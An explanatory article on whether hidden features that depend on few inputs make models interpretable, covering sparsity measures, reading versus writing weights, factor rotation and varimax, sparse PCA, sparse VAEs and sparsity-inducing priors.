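# Do hidden features that depend on few inputs make a model interpretable?

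## What it means for a feature to depend on few inputs

The inputs to a machine-learning model are measured variables, such as the pixels of an image, the answers to a questionnaire, or the amino acids along a protein. From these, most models compute or infer unmeasured quantities, called hidden features, and use them to make a prediction or to reproduce the data. Neural-network researchers also call them hidden units, and statisticians call them latent factors or components. The numbers that relate a hidden feature to the inputs are its weights, which the model learns from data. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained model's hidden features represent and how the model uses them.

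A feature is easier to interpret when most of its weights are zero. *Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2014) gives an example from intelligence testing, in which a component equals half the inductive-reasoning score plus half the deductive-reasoning score. The paper interprets this component as a person's logic skills, and few people would object. A component that mixed twenty scores, some with negative weights, would be hard to interpret. The two-score component is localised, meaning that its weights are large on only a few inputs and zero or near zero on the rest.

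### Sparse weights and sparse activity

Sparsity can mean two different things. A model has weight sparsity if most connections between features and inputs are zero, regardless of the data point. It has activation sparsity if few features are active on any one data point, though each feature may be connected to every input.

A model with 27 inputs and 100 features has 2,700 possible connections between them. If each feature has only two non-zero weights, 200 of those connections exist, and they are the same 200 for every data point, even if all 100 features are active at once. If instead every feature draws on all 27 inputs but only five features are active on a typical data point, describing that data point takes only five features, but finding out what any one of them responds to still means looking at 27 weights.

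In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set weight sparsity and activation sparsity separately. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Python code. In their sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights and 1 in 4 activations were non-zero. Making the weights sparser also made some of the internal activations sparser, so the two are not independent in practice. Either kind of sparsity can lead to localised features, so a localised feature is not by itself evidence of which kind produced it. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) recounts that researchers first obtained such features in fully connected networks by penalising activations, and only later by penalising weights.

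The term "sparse autoencoder" is used for two different kinds of network. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input through a layer of hidden features. *Learning Compositional Representations of Interacting Systems with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson, 2019) uses "sparse autoencoder" for one whose weights are mostly zero. In work on language models, the term, usually shortened to SAE, means a network that represents a model's internal activations with a few active features out of many. "Weight-sparse autoencoder" is a clearer name for the network Tubiana and colleagues trained.

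### Three ways to count

The simplest measure is the number of non-zero weights, which statisticians call the cardinality or L0 norm. It works well when a training method sets weights to exactly zero, as Gao and colleagues' method does. It works poorly otherwise because, as Hurley and Rickard (2008) point out in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, it treats an infinitesimal weight like a large one, so a little noise makes every feature look dense. Counting only the weights above a threshold helps, but the result then depends on the threshold.

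The participation number avoids the threshold. For a feature with weights w it is

(Σw²)² / Σw⁴

and it equals k when k weights are equal in size and the rest are zero. With 27 inputs and two weights of 1, the sum of squares is 2 and so is the sum of fourth powers, which gives 2²/2 = 2. The result need not be a whole number: weights of 3 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because the larger weight dominates. Physicists introduced the measure to classify atomic vibrations in disordered lattices, according to *Moments of the inverse participation ratio for the Laplacian* (2015), and many papers report its inverse, the inverse participation ratio, which is large when a feature is localised.

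A dense feature has a participation number well below its number of inputs. If all 27 weights are random draws from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, their squares average 1 and their fourth powers average 3, so a feature with no localisation should have a participation number of about 27²/(27 × 3) = 9. (The small number of inputs pushes the typical value slightly higher, to between 9 and 10.) *Random matrix analysis of localization properties of Gene co-expression network* (2010) gives the general rule that the inverse participation ratio is about 3/N for N Gaussian components. *A Random Matrix Approach to Cross-Correlations in Financial Data* reports an average ratio near 0.003, equivalent to a participation number of about 333, for vectors with 1,000 components, almost all of which contribute.

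Kurtosis, the third measure, is high when a set of numbers has many small values and a few very large ones. Measured around zero, the kurtosis of N weights is N divided by the participation number, so for a fixed N, either one determines the other. Hurley and Rickard leave out the factor N, which makes their version the inverse participation ratio. The table gives the three measures for several patterns of 27 weights.

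| Pattern of 27 weights | Non-zero weights | Participation number | Kurtosis around zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| One non-zero | 1 | 1 | 27 |
| Two equal, the rest zero | 2 | 2 | 13.5 |
| Two equal, the rest a hundredth of their size | 27 | 2.0 | 13.5 |
| Random Gaussian | 27 | about 9 | about 3 |
| All equal | 27 | 27 | 1 |

Neither measure summarizes sparsity perfectly. Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures of sparsity against six desirable properties, and only the Gini index had all six. One property is that evening out two unequal weights should lower the measured sparsity. The participation number can fail this test because it depends mostly on the largest weights. For weights of 10, 3 and 1 it is 1.20, and replacing the 3 and the 1 with two 2s lowers it to 1.16, when it should rise.

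Published figures also depend on what the researchers put into the formula. Tubiana and colleagues studied artificial proteins with 27 sites, each holding one of 20 amino acids, so every feature has 20 weights per site. They pool those 20 weights into a single strength before counting sites. Pooling evens out the differences between sites, so dense Gaussian weights would score about 24.5 out of 27 instead of 9. Papers also apply kurtosis to different quantities. Gao and colleagues use it for activations, which are rarely exactly zero. In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025), it describes the input data, and the weights become localised when the data's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) is negative, so low kurtosis in the data goes with high kurtosis in the weights.

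### Reading and writing

A feature often has two lists of weights, though so far "the weights" has meant only one. The writing weights describe how the inputs change when the feature changes, and the reading weights describe how to compute the feature from the inputs. Either list can be sparse while the other is dense.

Suppose two hidden factors z₁ and z₂ generate three inputs through x = Wz, with

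W = [[1, 0], [1, 1], [0, 1]].

Written out, x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₁ + z₂ and x₃ = z₂. The first factor writes to two inputs, x₁ and x₂. To recover it from noisy measurements, the standard method is least squares, which gives the estimate

(2x₁ + x₂ − x₃)/3.

This estimate uses all three inputs, including x₃, which z₁ does not affect. The data give two separate estimates of z₁: x₁ alone and the difference x₂ − x₃. Least squares averages them and gives the first twice the weight of the second, because a difference of two measurements has twice the noise variance of one. It uses x₃ only to cancel the other factor's contribution to x₂. The participation number does not detect the extra input, since it is exactly 2 for both the writing weights (1, 1, 0) and the reading weights (2, 1, −1). The plain count of nonzero weights does, rising from 2 to 3.

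Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show what can go wrong when people confuse the two lists. In their example, one sensor records a brain signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the disturbance. The best way to extract the signal is to subtract the second recording from the first, which gives both sensors reading weights of equal size. A surgeon who used those weights to locate the source of the signal could cut in the wrong place.

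Making the reading weights sparse does not solve the problem. Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels with a known signal pattern and trained classifiers to detect the signal. With a sparsity penalty, a classifier's reading weights correlated at 0.65 with the true pattern, compared with 0.76 under a penalty that shrinks weights without zeroing them. Converting the reading weights into writing weights, using the covariance of the inputs, raised the correlation to at least 0.96 for every classifier. They conclude that sparse reading weights may extract a factor that appears in many channels, and that dense ones may extract a factor that appears in only one.

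Statisticians usually reserve "weights" for the reading weights and call the writing weights "loadings". The distinction rarely matters in ordinary principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises many variables by a few combinations of them, because the two are proportional, but it matters in sparse PCA, where each component may use only a few variables. *Sparse Correspondence Analysis for Contingency Tables* (2020) notes that most sparse PCA methods make the reading weights sparse and leave the loadings dense. In *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)*, Park, Ceulemans and Van Deun (2023) built a three-variable example with the same pattern of zeros as W above, and its reading weights were also all non-zero. Some models use a single set of weights for both reading and writing, such as the restricted Boltzmann machine, the two-layer probabilistic model that Tubiana and colleagues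 study.

In a matrix like W, a column with few non-zero entries means that a factor acts on few inputs, while a row with few non-zero entries means that an input depends on few factors. If 26 factors each act on the first of 27 inputs and on one other input, every factor is localised, yet the first input depends on all 26. If a single factor acts on all 27 inputs, every input has the simplest possible explanation, but the factor is as dense as it can be. Columns matter for naming a factor, and rows matter for explaining why an input took the value it did. Park and colleagues warn that when a method limits the loadings, some variable may end up with no factor at all, and then the model cannot account for it.

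### Few in which coordinates

The number of inputs a feature uses depends on how the data is described, and there is usually more than one way to describe it. If the 27 inputs are arranged in a row and a feature's weights follow a cosine wave along it, all 27 weights are non-zero and the participation number is 18, twice that of random weights. But if the same data is described by the strength of each wave instead of the value at each position, the feature uses only one input.

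A neuron in a trained network can depend on many inputs in one coordinate system and few in another. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to tell apart two kinds of synthetic image. About half the neurons came to respond to a small patch of pixels. The others came to respond to combinations of a few waves that stretched across the image, so they look dense in pixels but are sparse in wave coordinates. One reason to use pixels is that a camera measures them, but for sound one would probably prefer frequencies.

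The choice is harder deep inside a network, where the inputs to one feature are themselves hidden features. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) considers two layers with no non-linear step between them. One can rotate the first layer's output in any way and have the second layer undo the rotation. The network still computes the same function, but a weight vector that had two non-zero entries may now have hundreds. A non-linear step that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom to rotate. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the resulting coordinates a privileged basis, and holds that it makes sense to ask whether a single neuron is interpretable only in such a basis.

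Language models seem to lie between these cases. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) measured how concentrated the weights are when one reads linguistic and perceptual properties out of a model's hidden units. In every model, the weights were more concentrated in the model's own coordinates than after a random rotation. So those coordinates are not arbitrary, but a readout can be sparser than it would be after a random rotation and still use a great many units.

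### From few inputs to a separate part

People care about the number of inputs mostly because of what they infer from it. Tubiana and colleagues observe that weights on a limited number of sites are easier to interpret, and then describe the features as constituent parts that can recombine into new proteins. Much other work argues similarly, often without stating the steps. The full argument is that a person can name a localised feature, that a feature a person can name is a true part of the data or of the model's computation, and that such a part is a module, with a stable role that one can understand, remove or recombine without reference to the other parts. Each of these three steps is an empirical claim and can fail while the others hold.

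Whether a feature is localised can be calculated once the coordinates, direction and measure are chosen. Whether anyone can name it also depends on what the inputs are. A reader can guess a name for a feature that depends on two reasoning tests, but perhaps not for one that depends on two arbitrary coordinates in the middle of a network. A feature can also be nameable without having few inputs, since the average of twenty test scores is dense but easy to describe. Gao and colleagues measure interpretability mainly by the number of connections in a circuit (a small set of features and connections said to carry out one behaviour), but they call that number only a proxy. They spent roughly a researcher-day on each of three circuits to check by hand that they could understand them.

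A good name for a feature can still be false, as in the heartbeat example, where "the second sensor picks up the signal" is a clear but wrong reading of the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) separates a semantic question, whether the examples that activate a feature most have something in common, from a causal one, whether editing the feature changes the model's behaviour as predicted. For a model of data, the corresponding test is whether the feature matches something in the world, such as whether two protein sites it joins really touch. For a computation, the usual test is ablation, which means setting a part to zero or to its average value to see what changes. A faithful explanation matches how the model computes its output, as well as predicting that output correctly.

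Even a component that really does contribute to one behaviour may also contribute to others. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that in ordinary networks one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, so removing it to change one behaviour would disturb others. Weight sparsity reduces this sharing but does not rule it out. Gao and colleagues traced how one of their models decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The four components at the centre of that circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

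## How sparsity fixes the axes that ordinary factor models leave free

Suppose a large group of students takes four tests, in vocabulary, reading, algebra and geometry, and the scores on each test have mean 0 and variance 1. The two verbal tests correlate at 0.8, as do the two mathematical tests, but neither verbal test correlates with either mathematical one. Two pairs of hidden features explain these correlations equally well. The more natural pair is verbal ability and mathematical ability, each affecting two tests. The other is one feature that raises all four scores and another that raises the verbal scores and lowers the mathematical ones. Factor analysis, the standard statistical method for inferring hidden features from correlations, cannot distinguish between them.

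### Why every rotation fits equally well

Factor analysis assumes that the measured variables x come from a smaller number of factors y through x = Λy + ε. The matrix Λ holds the loadings, which are writing weights, and ε is noise that is independent from one variable to the next. The factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Two variables can then correlate only through the factors they share, as Shalizi shows in *Factor Models* (2016), and their covariance is the sum, over the factors, of the product of their loadings. For all the variables at once this gives

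Σ = ΛΛᵀ + Ω,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the variables and Ω is a diagonal matrix of noise variances.

The loadings enter this formula only through ΛΛᵀ. If Q is a rotation, so that QQᵀ is the identity matrix, then (ΛQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ = ΛQQᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ, and the rotated loadings imply the same covariances as the original ones. Sturma, Kranzlmüller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* that this makes it impossible to recover unrestricted loadings from a covariance matrix.

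In the example, the verbal factor can have loadings of √0.8, or about 0.89, on the two verbal tests and zero on the mathematical ones, and the mathematical factor can have the reverse. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives one factor with loadings of about 0.63 on all four tests, and another with 0.63 on the verbal tests and −0.63 on the mathematical ones. The covariance between the two verbal tests is still 0.8 (now 0.4 + 0.4), and the covariance between a verbal and a mathematical test is still 0 (now 0.4 − 0.4). The two dense factors are also easy to name, as "general ability" and "better with words than with numbers".

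If the factors and the noise are Gaussian, the means and covariances determine the whole distribution, so more data would not help fix the axes. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) traces this objection to a 1956 paper by Anderson and Rubin. It also notes that modern textbooks repeat the objection and then recommend rotating the factors anyway, because rotated factors are often easier to interpret.

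PCA also leaves the axes free here. The covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1.8, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so two components can explain 3.6 of the total variance of 4. But because the top two eigenvalues are equal, every component with weights of the form (cos θ, cos θ, sin θ, sin θ)/√2 has the same variance, 1.8.

| Weights on the four tests | Variance | Non-zero weights | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of fourth powers |
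|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | 1.8 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 | 1.8 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 |

Exact ties are rare in real data, and PCA normally determines the axes by ranking components by variance, which can force it to choose the dense ones. Suppose each verbal test correlates with each mathematical test at 0.05, which could easily happen by chance in a small sample. The dense axes then have variances of 1.9 and 1.7 and become the only PCA solution, although the data have hardly changed.

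### Choosing axes by their fourth powers

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in the 1930s that analysts pick the rotation with the most zeros, which he called simple structure. He rotated factors by hand and checked the result by plotting the factors in pairs. In a convincing plot, most points lay near the origin or along two streaks, and the analyst drew the axes through the streaks.

Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, replaced the hand-drawn axes with a formula. It finds the rotation that maximises the variance of the squared loadings within each factor, summed over the factors. When the weight vectors are perpendicular and have unit length, this amounts to maximising the sum of the fourth powers of all the weights, as Chen and Rohe (2021) show in *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis*. For the four tests, that sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the two sparse axes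 and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the two dense ones. At an angle θ from the sparse axes it is 1 − ½ sin²(2θ), so varimax returns the sparse axes. For a weight vector of unit length, the sum of fourth powers is 1 divided by the participation number, so varimax in effect finds axes with low participation numbers.

In the journal version of the varimax paper, Rohe and Zeng (2023) explain the role of the fourth power with a single point on a circle. If x₁² + x₂² = 1, then x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ = 1 − 2x₁²x₂², which is largest when either coordinate is zero. A rotation cannot change the sum of squares, but it can concentrate the squares in fewer coordinates, which increases the sum of fourth powers.

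Varimax always returns some axes, even for a round cloud of points with no streaks in it. Thurstone wrote that such a plot "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". So a sparse-looking result is not enough to show that the chosen axes estimate anything, and we need to know under what conditions they do.

### When the rotation is an estimate

James Clerk Maxwell showed in 1860 that the Gaussian is the only distribution for which independent variables look the same after any rotation, so independent factors with any other distribution must leave some trace of their axes in the data. Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax can recover the axes if the factors are leptokurtic, meaning that their kurtosis around the mean is above the Gaussian value of 3.

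A short calculation by Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, makes clear why kurtosis matters. Take independent factors with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis κ, and mix them with weights a whose squares sum to 1. The expected fourth power of the mixture is

3 + (κ − 3)Σa⁴.

An axis that matches one true factor has Σa⁴ = 1, and an equal mixture of two factors has Σa⁴ = 0.5. If κ is 6, the true axis scores 6 and the mixture 4.5, so varimax finds the true axis. If κ is 3, both score 3, so varimax can't determine the rotation. If κ is 1, as it is for a factor that takes two opposite values equally often, the true axis scores 1 and the mixture 2, so varimax returns the wrong axes even with unlimited data.

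Rohe and Zeng's theorem requires the data points to be independent draws from one distribution and the factors to be independent of one another, as well as leptokurtic. It also puts limits on the tails of the factors and the noise, and it lets the number of variables grow in proportion to the number of data points. Under these conditions the rotated components converge to the true factors, except that their order and signs remain arbitrary. (With two factors that leaves eight equivalent answers, all with the same axes.)

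Any variable that is zero with probability above 5/6, but not always zero, is leptokurtic, so a sparse enough factor meets the condition that makes the rotation recoverable. Rohe and Zeng conclude that Thurstone was unknowingly checking this condition when he checked his plots for streaks and zeros. A factor that is simply present or absent is leptokurtic only if it is present in fewer than about 21% of cases or more than about 79%.

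So far the zeros have been in the values a factor takes across data points, which is activation sparsity. Rohe and Zeng's algorithm also rotates the loadings, and the theorem applies to the loadings if they also behave like independent leptokurtic draws. Only this version concerns weight sparsity, and it treats the variables as the data points. The four tests do not quite meet its conditions, because each test belongs to exactly one factor, so a zero in one column of loadings implies a non-zero entry in the other, and the columns are not independent. Rohe and Zeng treat such cases separately, proving that for networks whose members each belong to one group, the method still works if one skips the usual step of subtracting the averages.

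Han and Zhang found that, for a fixed kurtosis above 3, the number of data points varimax needs grows at least as fast as the square of the number of factors, and that slightly more than this is enough. With fewer, varimax almost certainly fails, even without noise. The sample size they prove sufficient includes a term proportional to 1/(κ − 3)², where κ is the kurtosis. This term grows a hundredfold when κ falls from 4 to 3.1, though they leave open whether so much data is necessary. If the same result is applied to loadings, the sample size is the number of variables, so testing more students would not help.

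The theorem describes the best possible rotation, but a program may not find it, because the varimax criterion has many local optima where the search can stop. Bing, He and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax*, knew of no existing varimax algorithm proven to avoid this. They propose finding one axis at a time and prove that each search ends near a true axis if it starts close enough to one.

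Another approach relies on zeros in the loadings and does not need leptokurtic factors. *Identification Through Sparsity in Factor Models* (2020) shows that, if the loading matrix is sparse enough, minimising the sum of absolute loadings over rotations recovers the individual loading vectors. Sturma and colleagues study the case where the analyst already knows which loadings are zero. This knowledge can fix the remaining loadings up to sign, but only if each factor acts on at least three variables. If a verbal factor acts on only two tests, the data determine only the product of their loadings, so 0.95 and 0.84 fit as well as 0.89 and 0.89, with different noise variances. With a third verbal test, the covariances between tests would determine each loading up to sign, since the square of the first loading equals σ₁₂σ₁₃/σ₂₃.

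Rohe and Zeng's applications suggest that the method often finds real structure, but that localisation needs checking. In a matrix of citations among 22,688 academic journals, the rotated loadings picked out recognisable disciplines. With 300,000 *New York Times* articles, they computed 50 components and discarded twelve before interpreting the rest, because a few outlying articles dominated each of the twelve. The discarded components were highly localised, but on articles instead of words.

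### Sparse PCA

Sparse PCA builds the limit on non-zero weights into the search for components. To find one component, it solves

maximise vᵀΣv, subject to ‖v‖₂ = 1 and at most k non-zero entries in v.

The quantity vᵀΣv is the variance of the component with weights v, and the condition ‖v‖₂ = 1 stops it from growing without limit. With k = 2, sparse PCA can choose among six pairs of the four tests. The two same-subject pairs each reach a variance of 1.8, while the four pairs that mix a verbal test with a mathematical one reach only 1. Sparse PCA therefore returns a sparse axis that uses the tests of one subject, with no loss of variance.

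Once the k variables are known, the rest is an ordinary eigenvalue problem on a k × k matrix. Choosing the variables is the hard part. There are 351 ways to choose 2 variables from 27, but about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 from 1,000, and the best set of ten may not contain the best set of nine. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time, though clever search can solve some cases exactly.

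Most methods replace the count of non-zero weights with the sum of their absolute values, ‖v‖₁, as the lasso does in regression. A unit vector with k non-zero entries has ‖v‖₁ of at most √k, reached when those entries are equal in size, so a low limit on the sum rules out weights spread evenly over many variables. In the example, a limit of √2 admits the sparse axes, which reach it exactly, and excludes every other axis with variance 1.8. Many of these algorithms use soft-thresholding, which moves each weight towards zero by a fixed amount t, stopping at zero. With t = 0.15, a weight of 0.10 becomes 0, as intended, but a weight of 0.70 also shrinks, to 0.55.

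The best-known version, which Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in 2006 under the name SPCA, turns the problem into a regression. It minimises

‖X − XVUᵀ‖² + λ₁‖V‖² + λ₂‖V‖₁,

where X is the data, V computes the components from the variables, and U, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, reconstructs the variables from the components. The λ₂ penalty applies only to the reading weights V. Other methods find one sparse component, subtract its contribution from the data and search again, a procedure called deflation. Deflation is clean in ordinary PCA because each component is an eigenvector of Σ. A sparse component usually is not, and later components can overlap with it.

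Ordinary principal components have perpendicular weights and uncorrelated scores, and sparse components generally can't have both properties. In the example with cross-correlations of 0.05, the sparse axes are still perpendicular, and they explain the same total variance as the dense axes, 3.6, because they span the same plane. But the two sparse components have a covariance of 0.1, and requiring them to be uncorrelated would bring back the dense axes.

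In practice the loss of variance can be large. Chen and Rohe simulated 30 data sets with 100 variables and 16 sparse components, and gave each method the same limit on the sum of absolute weights. SPCA explained less than half as much variance as ordinary PCA. Chen and Rohe's own method, which rotates the components with varimax before soft-thresholding them, came closest to ordinary PCA. The simulation favoured their method because they had mixed the sparse components by a random rotation, whereas most sparse PCA methods assume that the principal components are already sparse. Still, in a separate test on simulated networks, their method found better solutions than a leading rival even by the rival's own criterion, which suggests that part of the loss comes from poor optimisation rather than from sparsity itself. Their method also has extra parameters, 240 for 16 components, that let every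 component interact with every other.

With two factors, rotation without thresholding can adjust only one angle, and no single angle can set four noisy loadings to zero at once. *Sparse estimation via nonconcave penalized likelihood in a factor analysis model* (2012) gives an example in which every variable truly depends on at most one factor, yet fitting the model and then rotating it produces far too many non-zero loadings. The paper recommends penalising the loadings while fitting the model. Another option is to let the factors correlate, as *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using Lᵖ Losses and Related Inference Problems* (2022) does. In the example with cross-correlations of 0.05, uncorrelated factors cannot have perfectly sparse loadings, because a verbal and a mathematical test can covary only if they share a factor. Two factors that correlate at 0.0625 reproduce the data with perfectly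 sparse loadings.

### Sparse selection in a nonlinear model

Unlike the models so far, a variational autoencoder (VAE) does not assume that factors combine linearly. One neural network computes the expected value of each variable from the factors, and another infers the factors from the data. This leaves much more freedom to choose axes, because a flexible network can compensate for a rotation of the factors and for many other distortions.

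Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, limit that freedom with the sparse VAE. It gives every variable j its own selector vector w_j, with one entry per factor, and models the variable as

x_j = f_j(w_j ⊙ z) + noise,

where z is the list of factors and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If the entry for a factor is zero, the variable cannot depend on that factor, so this is a nonlinear form of weight sparsity. A spike-and-slab prior pushes most entries close to zero.

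The theorem relies on anchor features, Moran and colleagues' term for measured variables that depend on only one factor. Each factor needs at least two anchors that depend on it through the same function. If the anchors are known, any two versions of the model that fit infinite data equally well have the same factors, except that the factors may be in a different order and each may be separately rescaled by an invertible, possibly nonlinear function. Another theorem shows that the anchors can be identified from the covariance matrix if two anchors for the same factor covary more strongly than an anchor and a non-anchor do, and if each factor's variance exceeds its covariance with any other factor. The last condition would fail for news articles in which sport and politics always appeared together.

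Unlike Rohe and Zeng's result, this one allows Gaussian and correlated factors. It covers the four tests if the two tests in each subject have the same loading, and this equality replaces the third test that Sturma and colleagues would require. The dense explanation fits the covariances just as well, but the anchor assumption excludes it because every test in it depends on both factors.

A factor with anchors also need not be localised. Some variables must depend on it alone, but it can affect any number of others. A film genre could influence the ratings of all 300 films in a data set and still be identifiable, provided that the ratings of two films depended on no other factor.

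Moran and colleagues tested the sparse VAE on simulated data with seven variables and two factors that correlated at 0.6. Starting from five possible factors, it switched off three and recovered the other two, whereas an ordinary VAE recovered only one of them well. Some of the anchors were scaled copies of each other rather than identical functions, so the method worked under slightly weaker conditions than the theorem requires. In a wider set of simulations, recovery declined only once the correlation between the factors passed about 0.4.

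In a sparse VAE fitted to real film ratings, one factor's four strongest films were all science fiction and another's were all children's animations. The model also predicted held-out ratings better than the alternatives. Non-negative matrix factorisation, an older linear method, found readable groups of films too, but predicted the ratings much worse, so readable groups are weak evidence that a model has found the right factors. The theorem does not show that a trained model has found them either, because it assumes infinite data and a perfect fit, and Moran and colleagues do not guarantee that their training procedure finds the solution the theorem describes. They also restrict the method to data in which each variable means the same thing in every example, which rules out most images.

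### What identifiability says about meaning

A model is identifiable if only one setting of its parameters can produce a given distribution of data, ignoring harmless changes such as sign and order. Without identifiability, two analysts could interpret the same data using different factors, and neither would be wrong. Uniqueness is easy to get, but Bing and colleagues quote Anderson and Rubin's view that most conditions for it are "more or less arbitrary ways of determining the factor loadings uniquely". Sparsity is a better condition than most when there is independent reason to expect it, for instance because a gene takes part in only a few biological processes.

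Even then, the axes are unique only for a given model with a fixed number of factors. Rohe and Zeng got broad groups such as medicine and mathematics from the journal citations when they used a few factors, and finer ones such as pure and applied mathematics when they used many. Identifiability does not determine which level of detail is the true one.

Sparsity also doesn't show that the factors exist. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that if a single hidden factor explained the correlations among school subjects, any four subjects would satisfy v₁₂v₃₄ = v₁₄v₂₃. School grades roughly did, and he concluded that there must be a general factor of intelligence. Shalizi calls this step a fallacy, because other models can produce the same pattern. The four tests fail Spearman's equation, with 0.64 on one side and 0 on the other, so one factor can't explain them, but two factors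 are not the only alternative. If a student's vocabulary directly improved their reading, so that the reading score equalled 0.8 times the vocabulary score plus unrelated noise, those two tests would correlate at 0.8 with no hidden verbal ability behind them, and sparse PCA would still return (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2.

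## How heavy-tailed priors concentrate weight on a few inputs

We can also read sparse PCA's penalty on absolute weights as a prior, a probability distribution that describes which weights we assume are likely before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, the updated distribution of the weights. Often the data fit both a hidden feature that uses many inputs a little and one that uses a few inputs a lot, and the answer then depends on the shape of the prior.

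### Priors as penalties

The posterior density is proportional to the likelihood (the probability of the data given the weights) times the prior density p(w). The posterior mode, which is the single most probable set of weights, therefore minimises

−log likelihood − log p(w).

The first term measures how badly the weights fit the data, and the second is a penalty determined by the prior. A Gaussian prior with variance σ² gives the penalty w²/(2σ²), used in ridge regression. A Laplace prior, whose density falls off as exp(−|w|/b), gives the penalty |w|/b, used in the lasso. *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (Bhadra, Datta and colleagues, 2017) uses this correspondence to compare penalties with priors.

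The Student-t prior has heavier tails than either, so it makes very large weights less surprising. Its penalty is

((ν + 1)/2) log(1 + w²/νγ²),

where γ is the scale and ν, the degrees of freedom, controls the tails. With ν = 1 it is the Cauchy distribution, and as ν grows it approaches a Gaussian. The priors differ most in how they treat a weight that is already large. With every scale set to 1, raising a weight from 10 to 11 adds 10.5 to the Gaussian penalty, 1 to the Laplace penalty and only 0.19 to the Cauchy penalty.

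Two other priors separate small weights from large ones more sharply. Under the spike-and-slab prior, a weight is exactly zero with probability 1 − π (the spike) and otherwise comes from a wide distribution, often a Gaussian with variance c² (the slab). The horseshoe prior replaces this on-off choice with a continuous one:

w_j ~ N(0, τ²λ_j²), with λ_j ~ half-Cauchy(0, 1).

The global scale τ shrinks all the weights towards zero, while a large local scale λ_j lets an individual weight stay far from zero. According to *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024), the resulting density is infinite at zero and has Cauchy-like tails.

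### Two interchangeable inputs

Suppose a feature has two thermometers as inputs, and they always agree. The weights affect its value only through their sum, so the data can determine that w₁ + w₂ = s but not how to divide s between them. The table gives the total penalty for an even split and for putting all of s on one input, with every scale set to 1.

| Prior | s = 1, even split | s = 1, one input | s = 10, even split | s = 10, one input |
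|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 0.5 | 25 | 50 |
| Laplace | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Cauchy | 0.45 | 0.69 | 6.5 | 4.6 |

Under the Gaussian prior the even split is always the most probable, because s²/4 + s²/4 is half of s². Under the Laplace prior every split with two non-negative weights has the same penalty. Under the Cauchy prior the comparison depends on s. Putting everything on one input has the lower penalty when

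1 + s²/γ² < (1 + s²/4γ²)²,

which simplifies to s > 2√2 γ, or about 2.8 times the scale. Below that, even this very heavy-tailed prior makes the even split more probable than a single large weight. For a general Student-t prior the threshold is 2√2 √ν γ, so with three degrees of freedom s must exceed 4.9 times the scale.

Neither of these splits is quite the best under a Cauchy prior when s is large. With γ = 1, the product (1 + w₁²)(1 + w₂²) equals s² + (1 − w₁w₂)², so for s above 2 the penalty is lowest when w₁w₂ = 1. The best weights are about 9.9 and 0.1 when s is 10, and 2 and 0.5 when s is 2.5. The Cauchy prior concentrates the weight without setting the smaller one to zero, because its penalty is flat at zero and a tiny weight adds almost nothing to the penalty.

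The horseshoe density is infinite whenever either weight is zero, so its mode puts all the weight on one input for any s. Under the spike-and-slab prior, one non-zero weight is usually more probable than two. With π = 0.1, the odds given s that exactly one weight is non-zero, rather than both, are 25.5 × exp(−s²/4c²) to 1, or about 20 to 1 when s equals the slab width c. But once s exceeds 3.6c, two non-zero weights are more probable, because a Gaussian slab makes one very large weight less likely than two moderate ones.

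None of these priors can identify which thermometer matters. They treat the two inputs alike, so each weight's posterior average is s/2, even if nearly every sample puts most of the weight on one input. Bhadra and colleagues note that the lasso is unstable when inputs are strongly correlated. The elastic net, designed for such cases, adds a squared term to the lasso penalty, which restores the even split in this example. If an analyst names a feature after its one large weight, the name may reflect an arbitrary choice between inputs that carry the same information.

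### Small weights instead of zeros

The Laplace penalty has a sharp corner at zero, which lets the lasso set weights to exactly zero. But the lasso solution is only the mode of the posterior. Suppose a single measurement of a weight gives 0.5, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and the prior is Laplace with scale 1. The mode is exactly zero, yet only about 14% of samples from the posterior fall within 0.1 of zero, and none is exactly zero.

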